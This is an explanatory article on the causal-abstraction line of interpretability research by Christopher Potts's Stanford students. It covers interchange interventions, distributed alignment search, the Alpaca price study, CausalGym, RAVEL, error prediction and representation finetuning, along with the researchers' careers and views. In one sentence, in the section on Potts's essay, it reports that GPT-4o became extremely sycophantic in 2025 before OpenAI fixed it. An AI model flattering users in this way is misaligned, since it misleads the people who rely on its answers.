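# Christopher Potts's students and the spread of causal methods in AI interpretability

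## Who are the researchers Potts trained, and what work do they share?

Christopher Potts is a linguist at Stanford University whose group helped develop causal abstraction, a way of testing whether a neural network carries out a stated algorithm. This is part of interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained AI models. Potts came to the field from the study of meaning. Potts's publications include a 2005 book on conventional implicatures (side comments that a sentence conveys along with its main point) and later papers on politeness, sentiment and dialogue. Five of the doctoral students Potts has advised have taken up causal methods: Atticus Geiger, Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora, Jing Huang and, less often, Julie Kallini.

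### When does a network run an algorithm?

A neural network passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called its activation, which the next layer takes as input. Anyone who has a copy of the model can read every number, change it and run the model again, but people lack a description short enough to understand. In *Causal Abstraction*, the group's main statement of the theory, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) ask under what conditions a simple algorithm counts as a faithful account of such a system rather than just a plausible one.

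A network that adds two-digit numbers correctly may add the units, carry a one and add the tens, as children do at school. It may also use a quite different method that gives the same sums, and we can't tell which it uses from correct answers alone.

Philosophers argued over a version of this question long before language models existed. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, revisit an early proposal that a physical system runs a program if its states map onto the program's states and the transitions match. Critics replied that this condition is far too easy to meet, since with a free choice of mapping, almost any object counts as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard defend a stricter condition, that the mapping must still hold when someone changes a quantity in the algorithm and makes the matching change in the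 network.

To make this exact, they write both the network and the algorithm as causal models. A causal model is a set of variables, each with a rule that computes its value from the values of others. The variables can be individual activation values in a network, and are the intermediate results in an algorithm. An intervention overrides a variable's rule and holds the variable at a chosen value.

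Their worked example is a small logic circuit with four inputs, A1 to A4, each 0 or 1. A variable B1 is 1 when A1 and A2 match, B2 is 1 when A3 and A4 match, and the output C is 1 when B1 and B2 match. They pair it with a network that has four inputs, two layers of four units and a single output. No unit stands for B1, but the first two units of the first layer each subtract one of the first two inputs from the other, in opposite orders, and replace negative results with zero. These two units are therefore equal exactly when the inputs match. This lets them map the network onto the circuit by treating B1 as 1 when the first pair of units is equal, B2 as 1 when the second pair is equal, and C as 1 when the network's output is zero.

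Now give both systems the input 1, 1, 0, 1. In the circuit B1 is 1 and B2 is 0, so C is 0. Force B2 to 1 and C flips to 1. The matching change in the network is to set both units of the second pair to zero. Its output then drops to zero, which the dictionary translates as C = 1. The circuit is an abstraction of the network because agreement of this kind holds for all the matching interventions, and not just for the one in the example. In symbols, for a low-level model L (the network), a high-level model H (the algorithm) and any permitted intervention i on L:

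$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(L_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Here ω translates the intervention into the algorithm's terms, and τ translates the resulting values. Running the network with the intervention and then translating the resulting values must give the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the algorithm with it.

Paul Rubenstein and colleagues, not Potts or his students, introduced this condition, publishing it in 2017 under the name "exact transformation". In 2019, Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern developed the stricter kind of abstraction, in which each high-level variable has its own separate set of low-level ones. Researchers had applied such ideas to weather patterns and brain data. But a neural network typically spreads a concept over many neurons that also serve other concepts, so the sets overlap, which the older theory could not handle. Geiger and colleagues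 removed the restriction by allowing interventions that edit a variable's rule, whereas the older ones replaced it outright. Within that wider class, they identified the interventions that behave as if they acted on separate variables in a re-described network.

That paper has eleven authors, including Potts, Wu, Arora, Huang and Noah Goodman, a Stanford cognitive scientist. Geiger and Thomas Icard, a Stanford philosopher, are the corresponding authors. Icard also co-wrote the 2025 philosophical paper, without Potts. So the theory has at least three senior contributors at Stanford, and Icard seems to have contributed at least as much to the formal side as Potts.

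Nobody can try every intervention on a large model, so the group tests a sample. The researchers usually copy part of an activation from one input's run into another's, which is called an interchange intervention. A later method, distributed alignment search, learns which part of the activation to copy. Geiger and colleagues, who defend the theory, grant that loose rules about which mappings to allow may justify too many claims about what a system represents.

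### The advising relations

Potts lists nineteen former doctoral students as primary advisees, including Geiger and Wu. Sixteen of the nineteen have degrees in linguistics. Arora, Huang and Kallini have not yet finished their doctorates.

Geiger has the longest connection to Potts. As a Stanford undergraduate, Geiger worked on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and built an artificial dataset for it from logical models. Geiger's 2019 honours thesis examined whether neural networks trained on the task could perform natural logic reasoning, meaning inference that works directly on the words of a sentence. The thesis won Stanford's Firestone Medal, and Geiger's CV names Potts and Icard as its advisers. Geiger completed a doctorate in linguistics in 2023, with Icard as co-chair and Goodman and the psychologist Michael Frank as further mentors.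 In *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, a talk published by the safety organisation FAR.AI, Geiger (2024) recalled realising as an undergraduate that nobody had precisely defined what it means to implement an algorithm.

Wu's first degree was in aerospace engineering, according to Wu's CV. Potts supervised Wu's 2022 master's thesis in Stanford's Symbolic Systems programme, and then Wu's doctorate in computer science, with Christopher Manning as co-chair. Wu completed the doctorate in 2026 and now works on interpretability at Google DeepMind.

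Arora joined Stanford's computer science department in September 2023, after a degree in computer science and linguistics at Georgetown University. Arora is advised jointly by Potts and Dan Jurafsky, also a Stanford computational linguist. Arora says it isn't possible to say which of them is the main adviser, having deliberately never told the registrar. Stanford lists Potts as the dissertation adviser for both Arora and Huang. Huang also names a second adviser, the computer scientist Diyi Yang, who is joint senior author with Potts on Huang's 2024 paper about how language models memorise text word for word.

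Stanford lists Julie Kallini among Potts's doctoral students in the programme but records no dissertation role for Potts yet. TWIML's *Julie Kallini*, a podcast biography, names Potts and Jurafsky as advisers and describes research on tokenization (how a model splits text into units), model architecture and computational linguistics. Kallini is not an author of the main theory paper. Kallini's link to causal abstraction is a 2024 paper on whether language models can learn impossible languages. Geiger counts it among the studies that use the framework in a set of 2026 lecture slides, *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*.

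### The Pr(Ai)²R Group and Goodfire

In October 2023, with the doctorate nearly done, Geiger founded the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group (Pr(Ai)²R), a remote non-profit that offered research internships to students in different countries. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for it. The grant notice, *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group*, lists $737,000 over two years for interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme under Geiger.

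The theory paper lists both the group and Stanford. It first appeared in January 2023, before the group existed, and was published in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. Otherwise the group's output is hard to separate from Geiger's other collaborations. ML Anthology's publication list, *Geiger, Atticus*, includes two papers at the 2026 ICLR conference, one on how language models track what characters in a story believe and one on how they retrieve entities mentioned earlier in a text. Geiger's co-authors on these papers include Nikhil Prakash, David Bau, Yoav Gur-Arieh and Mor Geva, none of whom was a Potts student. Goodfire, an interpretability research company, also claims a share in both papers. Goodfire's *Research* lists the entity paper under October 2025, and the company's fellowship advertisement that autumn gave the belief paper as an example of the "causal analysis"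 fellows could do with Geiger.

Stanford University's *Course description* for its spring 2026 interpretability course lists Geiger's affiliation as Goodfire. Geiger had evidently joined the company by then, although an undated version of Geiger's homepage mentions only the Pr(Ai)²R Group. Geiger continued to teach at Stanford after the move to industry, and the other instructors on the course were Icard, Huang and Amir Zur. Zur had written an undergraduate honours thesis with Potts in 2023.

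### Different reasons for doing the work

The researchers share a method but hold different views of what interpretability is for. In the 2024 talk, Geiger divided its possible uses into predicting, controlling and understanding models. Prediction means training a small classifier on activations to detect, say, whether a text is in French, and Geiger thought the technique had changed little since about 2016. Geiger was sceptical about control. The fashionable approach was steering, which edits a model's activations while it runs, and Geiger had not yet seen a setting where it was clearly better than further training or a well-written prompt.

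Geiger thought the core of the field was understanding, which strictly meant finding the algorithm, and sharply criticized sparse autoencoders on that basis. These are second networks, trained without labels, that rewrite a model's activations as a few active features out of many. They learn only from activations the model produces without intervention, which Geiger compared to doing science without experiments. Asked about researchers who test their hypotheses in an ad hoc way, however, Geiger replied that the full formalism is "basically never necessary". Geiger cared more that researchers say beforehand what would count as success and admit it if they fall short.

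Since then Geiger has moved towards studying the shapes that activations form. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a May 2026 essay with Geiger as first author, argues that nobody can fully understand a computation without knowing the data structures it works on, and that in neural networks these are often curves and loops. The essay is less critical of sparse autoencoders and calls them valuable, but it objects that they tend to break a curve into many small, apparently unrelated pieces.

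Two papers from the same month, both with Geiger among the senior authors, bear on the older question about algorithms. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) steered Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B from one weekday to another. The model's answer passed through the days in order when they moved the activation along the loop on which the weekdays lie. Moving it in a straight line instead made probability jump between days that are not neighbours, so the loop affects the model's output.

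The shape of a model's representations need not matter for how it computes an answer. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how the same model works out which month comes six months after August. The model adds six and eight to get fourteen, using a general base-10 mechanism that also serves other tasks, and then converts fourteen to February. It also represents the months on a circle, so a researcher who had looked only at the circle would have wrongly concluded that the model counts around it in twelves.

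Arora starts instead from the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Rich Sutton's thesis that simple methods given more computing power keep beating systems built on human knowledge. Arora fully accepts this thesis and sees interpretability as the work that remains, because people who can't design better systems than the ones that learn for themselves can at least find out why those systems work. Arora thinks scientists are obliged to do this and engineers need to. On an earlier version of the homepage, Arora expressed enthusiasm for causal approaches and insights from linguistics, but disclaimed commitment to any particular line of work.

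Potts does not think Sutton's lesson counts against interpretability. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), an essay for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised that August, Potts answers six objections to the field, including Sutton's, and argues that insights from analysis need not lead to hand-built systems. Potts's example is research on how Transformers, the networks behind current language models, keep track of word order. Researchers found encodings that scale better than the original ones, and these helped make very long inputs possible. The example is fair, but it relies on a broad notion of interpretability, as Potts admits, and the sceptics Potts has in mind probably mean something narrower.

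Potts also replies that neural networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things. This seems too quick. Geiger, Harding and Icard begin their paper by citing many writers who held that even perfect access to a brain would leave its workings unexplained. Access makes experiments easier to run, but somebody still has to think of the right algorithm to test.

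Potts concedes most of the sceptics' case on safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's standing instructions. As far as the public knew, studying the model's internals played no part. If a livelihood depended on it, Potts would put the near-term money into adversarial testing of behaviour and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. The essay ends by advising the field to "diversify away from AI safety". Geiger, Wu, Arora and Huang all commented on the draft, but Potts took sole responsibility for its views. Those views are not an obvious fit with the Pr(Ai)²R Group, which had "alignment" in its name and received its grant from Open Philanthropy's programme on potential risks from advanced AI.

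## How do interchange interventions work, and what did the students add?

Almost all of the group's experiments use one operation, the interchange intervention, which needs two inputs. Potts illustrates it with an arithmetic example. Suppose a language model correctly completes "2 * (3 + 5) =" with 16. A person would probably add 3 and 5 first, remember the 8 and then double it. The model may do the same and store the 8 in an activation at some layer. To test whether a particular activation stores the 8, a researcher takes the following steps.

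1. Run the model on the base input, 2 * (3 + 5), and check that it answers 16.
2. Run it on the source input, 3 * (2 + 1), check that it answers 9, and save the activation under test. If the hypothesis is right, this activation stores the source's inner sum, 3.
3. Run the base input again. When the model reaches the chosen layer, overwrite the activation with the saved one and let the later layers carry on from there.
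4. Compare the new answer with the prediction. An algorithm that doubles the inner sum, with the inner sum forced to 3, gives 2 * 3 = 6.

An answer of 6 would be good evidence because it isn't the right answer to either input. If the model still answers 16, the later layers aren't getting the inner sum from this activation. An answer of 9 would suggest that the activation already holds the source's final result. An answer of 24 would suggest that it holds the source's number outside the brackets, since 3 * 8 = 24. If the source were 2 * (2 + 1), swapping in either the inner sum or the final result would give 6, so the answer wouldn't show which one the activation held.

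A small classifier, or probe, might also predict the inner sum from the activation, but that wouldn't show that later layers use the sum. The group first published a swapping experiment in Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, shortly after Jesse Vig and colleagues introduced the same operation.

### Counting the successes

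One correct prediction may be luck, so researchers repeat the swap over many pairs of inputs and report the share that come out as predicted. This is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\mathrm{IIA}=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{(b,s)\in P}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)=\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big]$$

P is the set of tested pairs, each with a base b and a source s. The first term in the brackets is the network's output on b after the part that should hold the variable V takes the value it has on s. The second is the algorithm's output after the same swap. Each pair counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swap changes nothing, and IIA is ordinary accuracy.

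*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) examines whether such explanations are unique. In that paper, a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the algorithm and in the network. A second algorithm could still fit equally well, and the result holds only for the inputs tested.

Partial scores are harder to interpret. A score of 80% could mean that the algorithm is right for most inputs and wrong for the rest, or that it is right throughout but the network makes ordinary mistakes at the task. A raw percentage can also make the hypothesis look better than it is. If half of the swaps should leave the answer unchanged, a network whose answer never changes after a swap still scores 50%, so the percentage is hard to interpret without a baseline.

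### Training a network to pass the test

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2021) turned the test into a training method called interchange intervention training. The paper illustrates it with a tiny network that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. The first hidden unit computes 0.45 times the first input plus 0.05 times the second, and the second hidden unit computes 0.05 times the first input plus 0.5 times the second. The network outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1.

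This network gets all four possible inputs right. The proposed algorithm stores each input in its own variable and then checks that both are 1, so the natural guess is that each hidden unit holds one variable. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 0) as the source, swapping the first variable gives the algorithm two 1s, so it outputs "true". The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base, gets 0.95, and outputs "false". Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, for an IIA of 81.25%.

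To fix this, the researchers replace the count in the formula for IIA with a penalty that training can reduce gradually:

$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow s}(b),\ \mathcal{N}_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\big)$$

Each training step performs a swap, compares the network's output with the algorithm's, and adjusts the network's weights to bring the two outputs closer. After one step, the toy network passes all 32 swaps and still gets all four inputs right. Geiger and colleagues prove that if the penalty reaches zero, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. The converse is not true, since the toy network reaches a perfect IIA with some penalty left.

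They also tried the method on larger networks. In one task, each image shows four handwritten digits in a grid, and the digit at the top left determines which of the other three is the answer. The training images left out some combinations, such as a 1, 2 or 3 at the top right, and the test images contained only the omitted combinations. An image-recognition network scored 99.1% on the training images and 0% on the test images after ordinary training. Interchange intervention training raised the test score to 93.9% and raised IIA on the test images from 20.6% to 94.9%.

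Most of that gain depended on also swapping activations between positions, which let the network train on the internal representation of a 2 at the top right without being given any image of one there. Without these swaps, the test score was 0.09%. Making more training data by cutting and pasting images, which relies on the same knowledge of the task, reached 90.9%. On accuracy alone, the new method was only slightly better.

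Interchange intervention training had a clearer advantage inside the network. On a sentence-inference task with the language model BERT, extra training data gave perfect accuracy but very low interchange intervention accuracy, whereas interchange intervention training brought both close to 100%. The gains were smaller in a navigation task. Even when the method was combined with another training method, the network got only 26% of routes right when their length was new to it, up from 6%.

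In the dissertation *Uncovering and inducing interpretable causal structure in deep learning models*, Geiger calls these two uses of the same intervention the "analysis mode" and the "training mode". The training mode has found some use elsewhere. For example, *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (2025) applies it to predicting the blood sugar of people with type 1 diabetes. But the training mode hasn't changed how companies build leading models. In the 2025 journal version of their main theory paper, Geiger and colleagues acknowledged that no state-of-the-art model had an architecture or training objective designed around interpretability.

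### Finding variables that no single neuron holds

To do this, researchers must know which part of the network to swap. In early studies, they tried one group of neurons after another, assuming that each variable had its own group. But concepts typically share neurons, as Paul Smolensky and others had argued as early as 1986.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the problem with another small network that checks whether both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden units are

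$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and it outputs "true" when they add up to more than 1.8. Again it gets every input right. Take (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, and swap the first unit. The algorithm predicts "true", but the units add up to only 1.54 and the network outputs "false".

The hidden units are the two inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. Rotating them back makes the first coordinate equal the first input. If the researcher swaps that coordinate and then rotates forward, the network outputs "true", and IIA over all the swaps is 100%. The first experiment failed on this same network because the researcher looked at neurons, while the variables lay along other directions.

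Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns such directions from examples. Each training example consists of a base, a source, the variable to swap and the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap. In the arithmetic case these would be 2 * (3 + 5), 3 * (2 + 1), the inner sum and 6. The network's weights stay frozen. Training changes only a matrix R, which has a row for each direction and a column for each neuron. Its rows are orthonormal, meaning that each has length one and is at right angles to the others. If b and s now stand for the activations on the base and the source, the edited activation is

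$$b' = b + R^\top(Rs - Rb)$$

Rb gives the position of the base activation along the chosen directions, and Rs gives the same for the source. Their difference is the change the edit has to make. Multiplying by the transpose, Rᵀ, converts this change back into neuron values.

For an example with two neurons and one direction, let b = (2, 0), s = (1, 3) and R = (1, 1)/√2, the diagonal direction. Then Rb = 2/√2 = √2 and Rs = 4/√2 = 2√2, so Rs − Rb = √2. Multiplying this difference by Rᵀ gives (1, 1), and adding that to b gives the edited activation, (2, 0) + (1, 1) = (3, 1).

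The edited point, (3, 1), has position 4/√2 along the diagonal, the same as the source, and 2/√2 along the other diagonal, (1, −1)/√2, the same as the base. So the edit moved the point only along the chosen direction, although both neurons have new values. Swapping whole neurons could not have done this, because it can only give (1, 0), (2, 3) or (1, 3).

DAS runs the rest of the network from the edited activation, compares the output with the algorithm's answer and adjusts R by gradient descent. The objective is the same as in interchange intervention training, but DAS adjusts only R, so the network can't change to fit the hypothesis.

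Geiger and colleagues first tried DAS on a network that compares two pairs of objects. The task is the same as the logic circuit's described earlier, but with arbitrary objects instead of 0s and 1s. In the network's first layer, DAS found directions for "the first pair is equal" and "the second pair is equal" with an IIA of 100%, while the best group of whole neurons in an exhaustive search reached 60%. Anyone can repeat this experiment with the free software library that *pyvene* (2024) describes.

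Their second experiment showed that a perfect IIA doesn't prove on its own that a network has already computed the variable at that point. They trained BERT to judge pairs such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and "A man is talking to someone in a car", where the first sentence entails the second because every taxi is a car. DAS found a subspace (a set of directions) that seemed to store whether one word entails the other, again with an IIA of 100%. But when the researchers searched inside this subspace, it split almost perfectly into a part for the first word and a part for the second. BERT was apparently storing the two words separately, and swapping both words also swaps the relation between them. The equality network passed the same check, because its subspace for "the first pair is equal" did not contain the identity of the first object.

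### The Alpaca study

DAS still left one choice to the researcher, the number of directions. For an activation of 1,024 numbers there are 1,024 possible sizes, and each needs its own training run. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, removed this step with a version called Boundless DAS. It rotates the whole activation and gives each rotated coordinate k a weight between 0 and 1:

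$$m_k=\sigma\!\left(\frac{k-\ell}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{u-k}{\beta}\right)$$

Here σ is a smooth step from 0 to 1, and ℓ and u are the lower and upper boundaries of the block of coordinates that belongs to the variable. The edited coordinate is (1 − m) parts base and m parts source. Because the boundaries are soft, gradient descent can adjust them together with the rotation. The number β shrinks during training, which sharpens the boundaries until each coordinate comes wholly from the base or wholly from the source. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) still trained DAS separately for several block sizes and kept the best result, instead of learning the boundaries.

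Wu and colleagues used Boundless DAS on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model with 7 billion parameters. Until then, researchers had applied causal abstraction only to small models that they had trained for one task. Wu and colleagues gave Alpaca an amount, such as 3.50 dollars, and asked it to say yes if the amount fell between two bounds, such as 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and no otherwise. Alpaca was right 85% of the time, which they somewhat overstate as near-perfect.

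The researchers wrote down four algorithms that each solve the task without error, and searched Alpaca for the intermediate variables of each. For example, if Alpaca checks the two bounds separately, copying the value of "below the upper bound" from a run with 3.50 dollars into a run with 9.50 dollars should change the answer from no to yes.

| Algorithm | Variable to find | Best IIA | IIA with random directions |
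|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | Whether the amount is above the lower bound | 0.90 | about 0.50 |
| Left and right boundary | Whether it is above the lower bound, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.86 | about 0.50 |
| Mid-point distance | The middle of the price range | 0.70 | about 0.60 |
| Bracket identity | The price range itself | 0.72 | about 0.60 |

The boundary checks clearly fit better, especially against the random baselines. The first two algorithms overlap, because a model that checks both bounds also checks the lower one. The low score for bracket identity is less informative than it looks, because the researchers searched only from the amount onwards, apart from one control position. Alpaca may well have stored the price range earlier in the text, where the range appears. The researchers also caution that any failed search may have missed a variable that the model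 represents in a non-linear way.

They then tested whether the directions still worked in new settings. Directions learned with a range of 5.49 to 8.49 dollars had an IIA of 0.94 on that range and 0.95 on a range of 2.51 to 5.51 dollars. Putting irrelevant text in front of the instruction lowered the score for the two-boundary algorithm from 0.86 to 0.83. Asking for "True" or "False" instead of yes or no lowered it by the same amount, but the directions worked less well in the last few layers, where the model prepares the word it will output.

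These tests matter because DAS can find apparent structure even in a network that has learned nothing, a weakness critics have since examined further. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on a model of the same design with random weights, the best IIA was 69%, slightly above the 66% from always giving the most common answer. That score fell to zero on the generalisation tests, so the structure in Alpaca was evidently of a different kind.

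Still, the study explains only a small part of what Alpaca does. It shows that the model compares the amount with each bound and combines the results, but not how it compares 3.50 with 1.30, which is arguably the harder part. Each variable also took up 5 to 10% of the activation, or about 200 to 400 directions, which seems like a lot for a yes-or-no value that could fit into one.

### One language for patching, autoencoders and steering

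By 2025 the field had many ways of editing activations and no agreed names for them. Some researchers used "activation patching" only for interchange interventions, while others also used it for deleting activations or transforming them arbitrarily. In the journal paper, Geiger and colleagues propose keeping "activation patch" as the broad term and using "interchange intervention" for swapping activations between inputs. They also restate the main methods as claims about a network, an algorithm and a translation between them.

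Ablation deletes an activation or replaces it with an average. It can be treated as a test of a very small algorithm with an input, an output and a switch for whether a capability is intact. An ablation may reveal that a model needs some concept, but the algorithm can't describe how the model uses that concept because it has no variable for the concept's value.

DAS and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are both treated as changes of variables, which describe an activation in new coordinates that a researcher can edit and then translate back. The rotation in DAS is exactly reversible. An SAE uses one small network to encode the activation and another to decode it, and the result only approximates the original. SAEs learn without labels, so a researcher has to work out afterwards which features, if any, correspond to a variable. They can then swap those features between a base and a source and compute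 an IIA, just as with DAS.

IIA becomes one of many possible scores, which differ in how they measure the similarity of two outcomes, which interventions they include and how often, and how they combine the results. IIA checks whether the outputs are equal and averages the results. Other researchers prefer to measure how much the probability of an answer changes, which also detects changes too small to alter the answer.

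Steering, which typically adds a fixed vector to an activation, fits the framework less well. The framework can accommodate it if the translation covers those additions instead of swaps between inputs. That is a large concession, because the resulting algorithm may describe little more than the steering adjustment and its effect. Geiger and colleagues accept that such an analysis may uncover how to control a network's reasoning but not how the network reasons. Successful interchange interventions imply some control over the model, but it is possible to control a model without finding a variable it uses. Their example is an activation with the same value for every input. Swapping it between inputs never has any effect, yet steering can push it to a new value and change the output.

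## What have the students found with these methods?

DAS always returns some direction, so the group needed to know whether it finds better ones than methods that need less compute. In *CausalGym*, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) compared seven methods on 29 grammatical tasks. In one task, the base is "The author near the senators", which a model should continue with "is", and the source is "The authors near the senators", which it should continue with "are". Each method supplies a single direction. The researchers replace the base activation's position along that direction with the source's and measure how far the odds move from "is" to "are". The score is the logarithm of this shift, so 0 means no effect and 3 means a roughly twentyfold change.

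They ran this on nine models from Pythia, a family built for research, ranging from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. On the largest, DAS scored 9.95, the weights of a linear probe scored 3.42, and the difference between the average singular and average plural activation scored 2.91.

But DAS is the only one of the seven methods that trains on the model's outputs, so it may force an answer instead of finding a mechanism. To check, Arora and colleagues trained every method on a nonsense version of each task, in which the model had to output "dog" in place of one answer and "give" in place of the other. They then subtracted each method's score on the nonsense version from its score on the real one. On the largest model, DAS then scored 2.48, the probe 3.79 and the difference in means 2.85. DAS kept its lead over the probe only in the three smallest models. Much of its advantage evidently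 came from its ability to make the model produce arbitrary outputs.

The same paper used DAS to follow how a one-billion-parameter Pythia model learned that "any" can follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed" but not the same sentence beginning with "The". Early in training, the model carried the negation directly to the end of the sentence. Later it began to pass the negation through intermediate words, abruptly adding first "has" and then "that". DAS found some effect even before training began, so these results call for caution, though the probe found largely the same locations.

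### Impossible languages

In linguistics, Noam Chomsky and others had claimed that language models learn languages impossible for humans as easily as real ones, and therefore can't teach us anything about language. Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested this claim in *Mission: Impossible Language Models*. They altered a small English corpus in various ways and trained GPT-2 small, a model design from 2019, on each version. Some versions shuffled the words and some reversed part of each sentence. In the subtlest, the marker for a singular or plural verb came four words after the verb.

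The models learned ordinary English faster than the altered versions, with clear gaps after about 500 training steps. Randomly shuffled English was the hardest to learn. Models trained on the counting rule were also worse at detecting violations of their rule than models trained on the natural rule.

In one of the three experiments, Kallini and colleagues used interchange interventions to look inside the models that had learned verb marking. They concluded that even the counting rule, which was unnatural and harder to learn, led to "natural, modular solutions".

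Critics dispute the wider conclusion. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that the hardest language consisted of random shuffles, and argues that models learned several of the other impossible languages easily. The point about shuffles is fair, since no learner could predict a random order, but it doesn't apply to the counting rule. The linguist Tim Hunter objected in 2025 that the original study never compared impossible languages with ones whose rules depend on phrases, the contrast Chomsky's side cares about.

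Both studies are now mostly of historical interest, because they used only English and models that were small even at the time. Most of Kallini's other work is on tokenization and model design.

### Separating facts about the same thing

A language model that has read "Paris" has to store the city's country, language and continent in the same activation. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether interpretability methods can separate such facts. Suppose a method picks out one part of the activation as holding the continent. Copying that part from a run on "Tokyo" into a run on "Paris" should make the model place Paris in Asia but still say that people there speak French. The method's score is the average of its success rates at changing the continent and preserving the other facts.

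The dataset covers 3,552 cities, as well as Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. The best method on Llama 2 7B was a new version of DAS that trains on both requirements at once. Its advantage over the SAE in the comparison is partly due to being trained on the test's objective, while the SAE was trained on unlabelled Wikipedia sentences. A perfect score is not always possible, because a model may not store two facts separately.

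### Predicting mistakes

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked whether knowing how a model solves a task on familiar inputs helps predict when it will fail on unfamiliar ones. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B Instruct.

One of their five tasks is the price question from the Alpaca study, where the model must say whether an amount lies between two bounds. The researchers already know where the model stores the result of each comparison. Suppose someone writes the prices in lira instead of dollars, and the model says yes. Their first method, counterfactual simulation, estimates whether that answer is right.

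1. Save the part of the activation that should hold, say, "below the upper bound".
2. Copy it into runs on k familiar questions that the model answers correctly.
3. Count how often the new answers are the ones that the algorithm predicts.

For a new input x, the score is

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathbf{1}\big[\mathcal{N}_{V\leftarrow x}(b_i)=\mathcal{A}_{V\leftarrow v}(b_i)\big]$$

where the b's are the familiar questions, V is the variable and v is the value that V must have had if the model's answer to x came from the algorithm. This is interchange intervention accuracy with only one source. Nobody needs to know the correct answer to x. The reasoning is that if the model really computed the variable, its value should work in any other question, whereas a garbled value will often fail.

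The second method, value probing, needs less computation. It trains a linear classifier on activations from familiar inputs to recognise the possible values of the variable, here true and false. For a new input, the score is the classifier's confidence in the most likely value. A low score means that the activation lies between the known values or in an unfamiliar region, and the method treats this as a sign of a mistake.

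Huang and colleagues compared these methods with two standard approaches. Confidence scores use the probability that the model gives to its own words. Correctness probing trains a classifier to separate right answers from wrong ones using the model's activations, usually those at the last word of the prompt. Unlike the new methods, it needs wrong answers to learn from.

Each method is scored by the chance that it ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. On familiar inputs, the causal methods did not consistently outperform the others. Counterfactual simulation was best on two tasks, but ordinary probing beat it on the price task, 0.955 to 0.907, and confidence scores beat it on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam.

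The picture changed on unfamiliar inputs. This table gives one change for each task, with the best of the confidence scores.

| Change to the input | Confidence | Ordinary probing | Counterfactual simulation | Value probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price task: new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.78 |
| Working out which of two people receives something: names in another language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 |
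| Facts from RAVEL: new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
| MMLU: distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Following an instruction: rephrased prompt | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

Counterfactual simulation came first in eight of ten such tests, and Huang and colleagues report an average gain of about 14% over earlier methods. But when they made the prompts in the instruction task longer, it scored 0.86, while the model's confidence in its answer scored 0.93. Its score also depends on how a researcher reads the answer. With the new currency, it scored only 0.62 when the researchers compared the first few words of the output instead of the actual yes or no.

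This is probably the best evidence so far that the group's idea of a mechanism is useful for something besides explanation. When the input changes, a feature that the model uses to reach its answer is more likely to keep tracking correct answers than one that merely correlates with them. The gains were largest where the researchers knew the algorithm well. On MMLU, which covers subjects from law to algebra, they knew little more than that the model has to choose an option, and the gain was small.

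That dependence is also the main limit, because somebody must first find the algorithm. The test sets had equal numbers of right and wrong answers, which is rare in real use. Each prediction also needs k extra runs of the model. Some early-layer activations had a near-perfect IIA but were poor predictors of mistakes, probably because the model computes them easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

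### From a test to an edit

Wu and Arora took DAS in another direction. In 2024, with Geiger, Potts and others, they introduced representation finetuning (ReFT), which adapts a model by editing its activations and leaves its weights alone. DAS takes the new position along its learned directions from a source. The main version of ReFT, called LoReFT, computes it from the activation itself:

$$h' = h + R^\top(Wh + c - Rh)$$

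Here h is the activation, and Wh + c replaces the term Rs in the DAS update. Training adjusts R, W and c until the model produces the desired text. With W = 0 and c = 2√2, LoReFT moves (2, 0) to (3, 1) in the earlier two-neuron example without the source that DAS needed.

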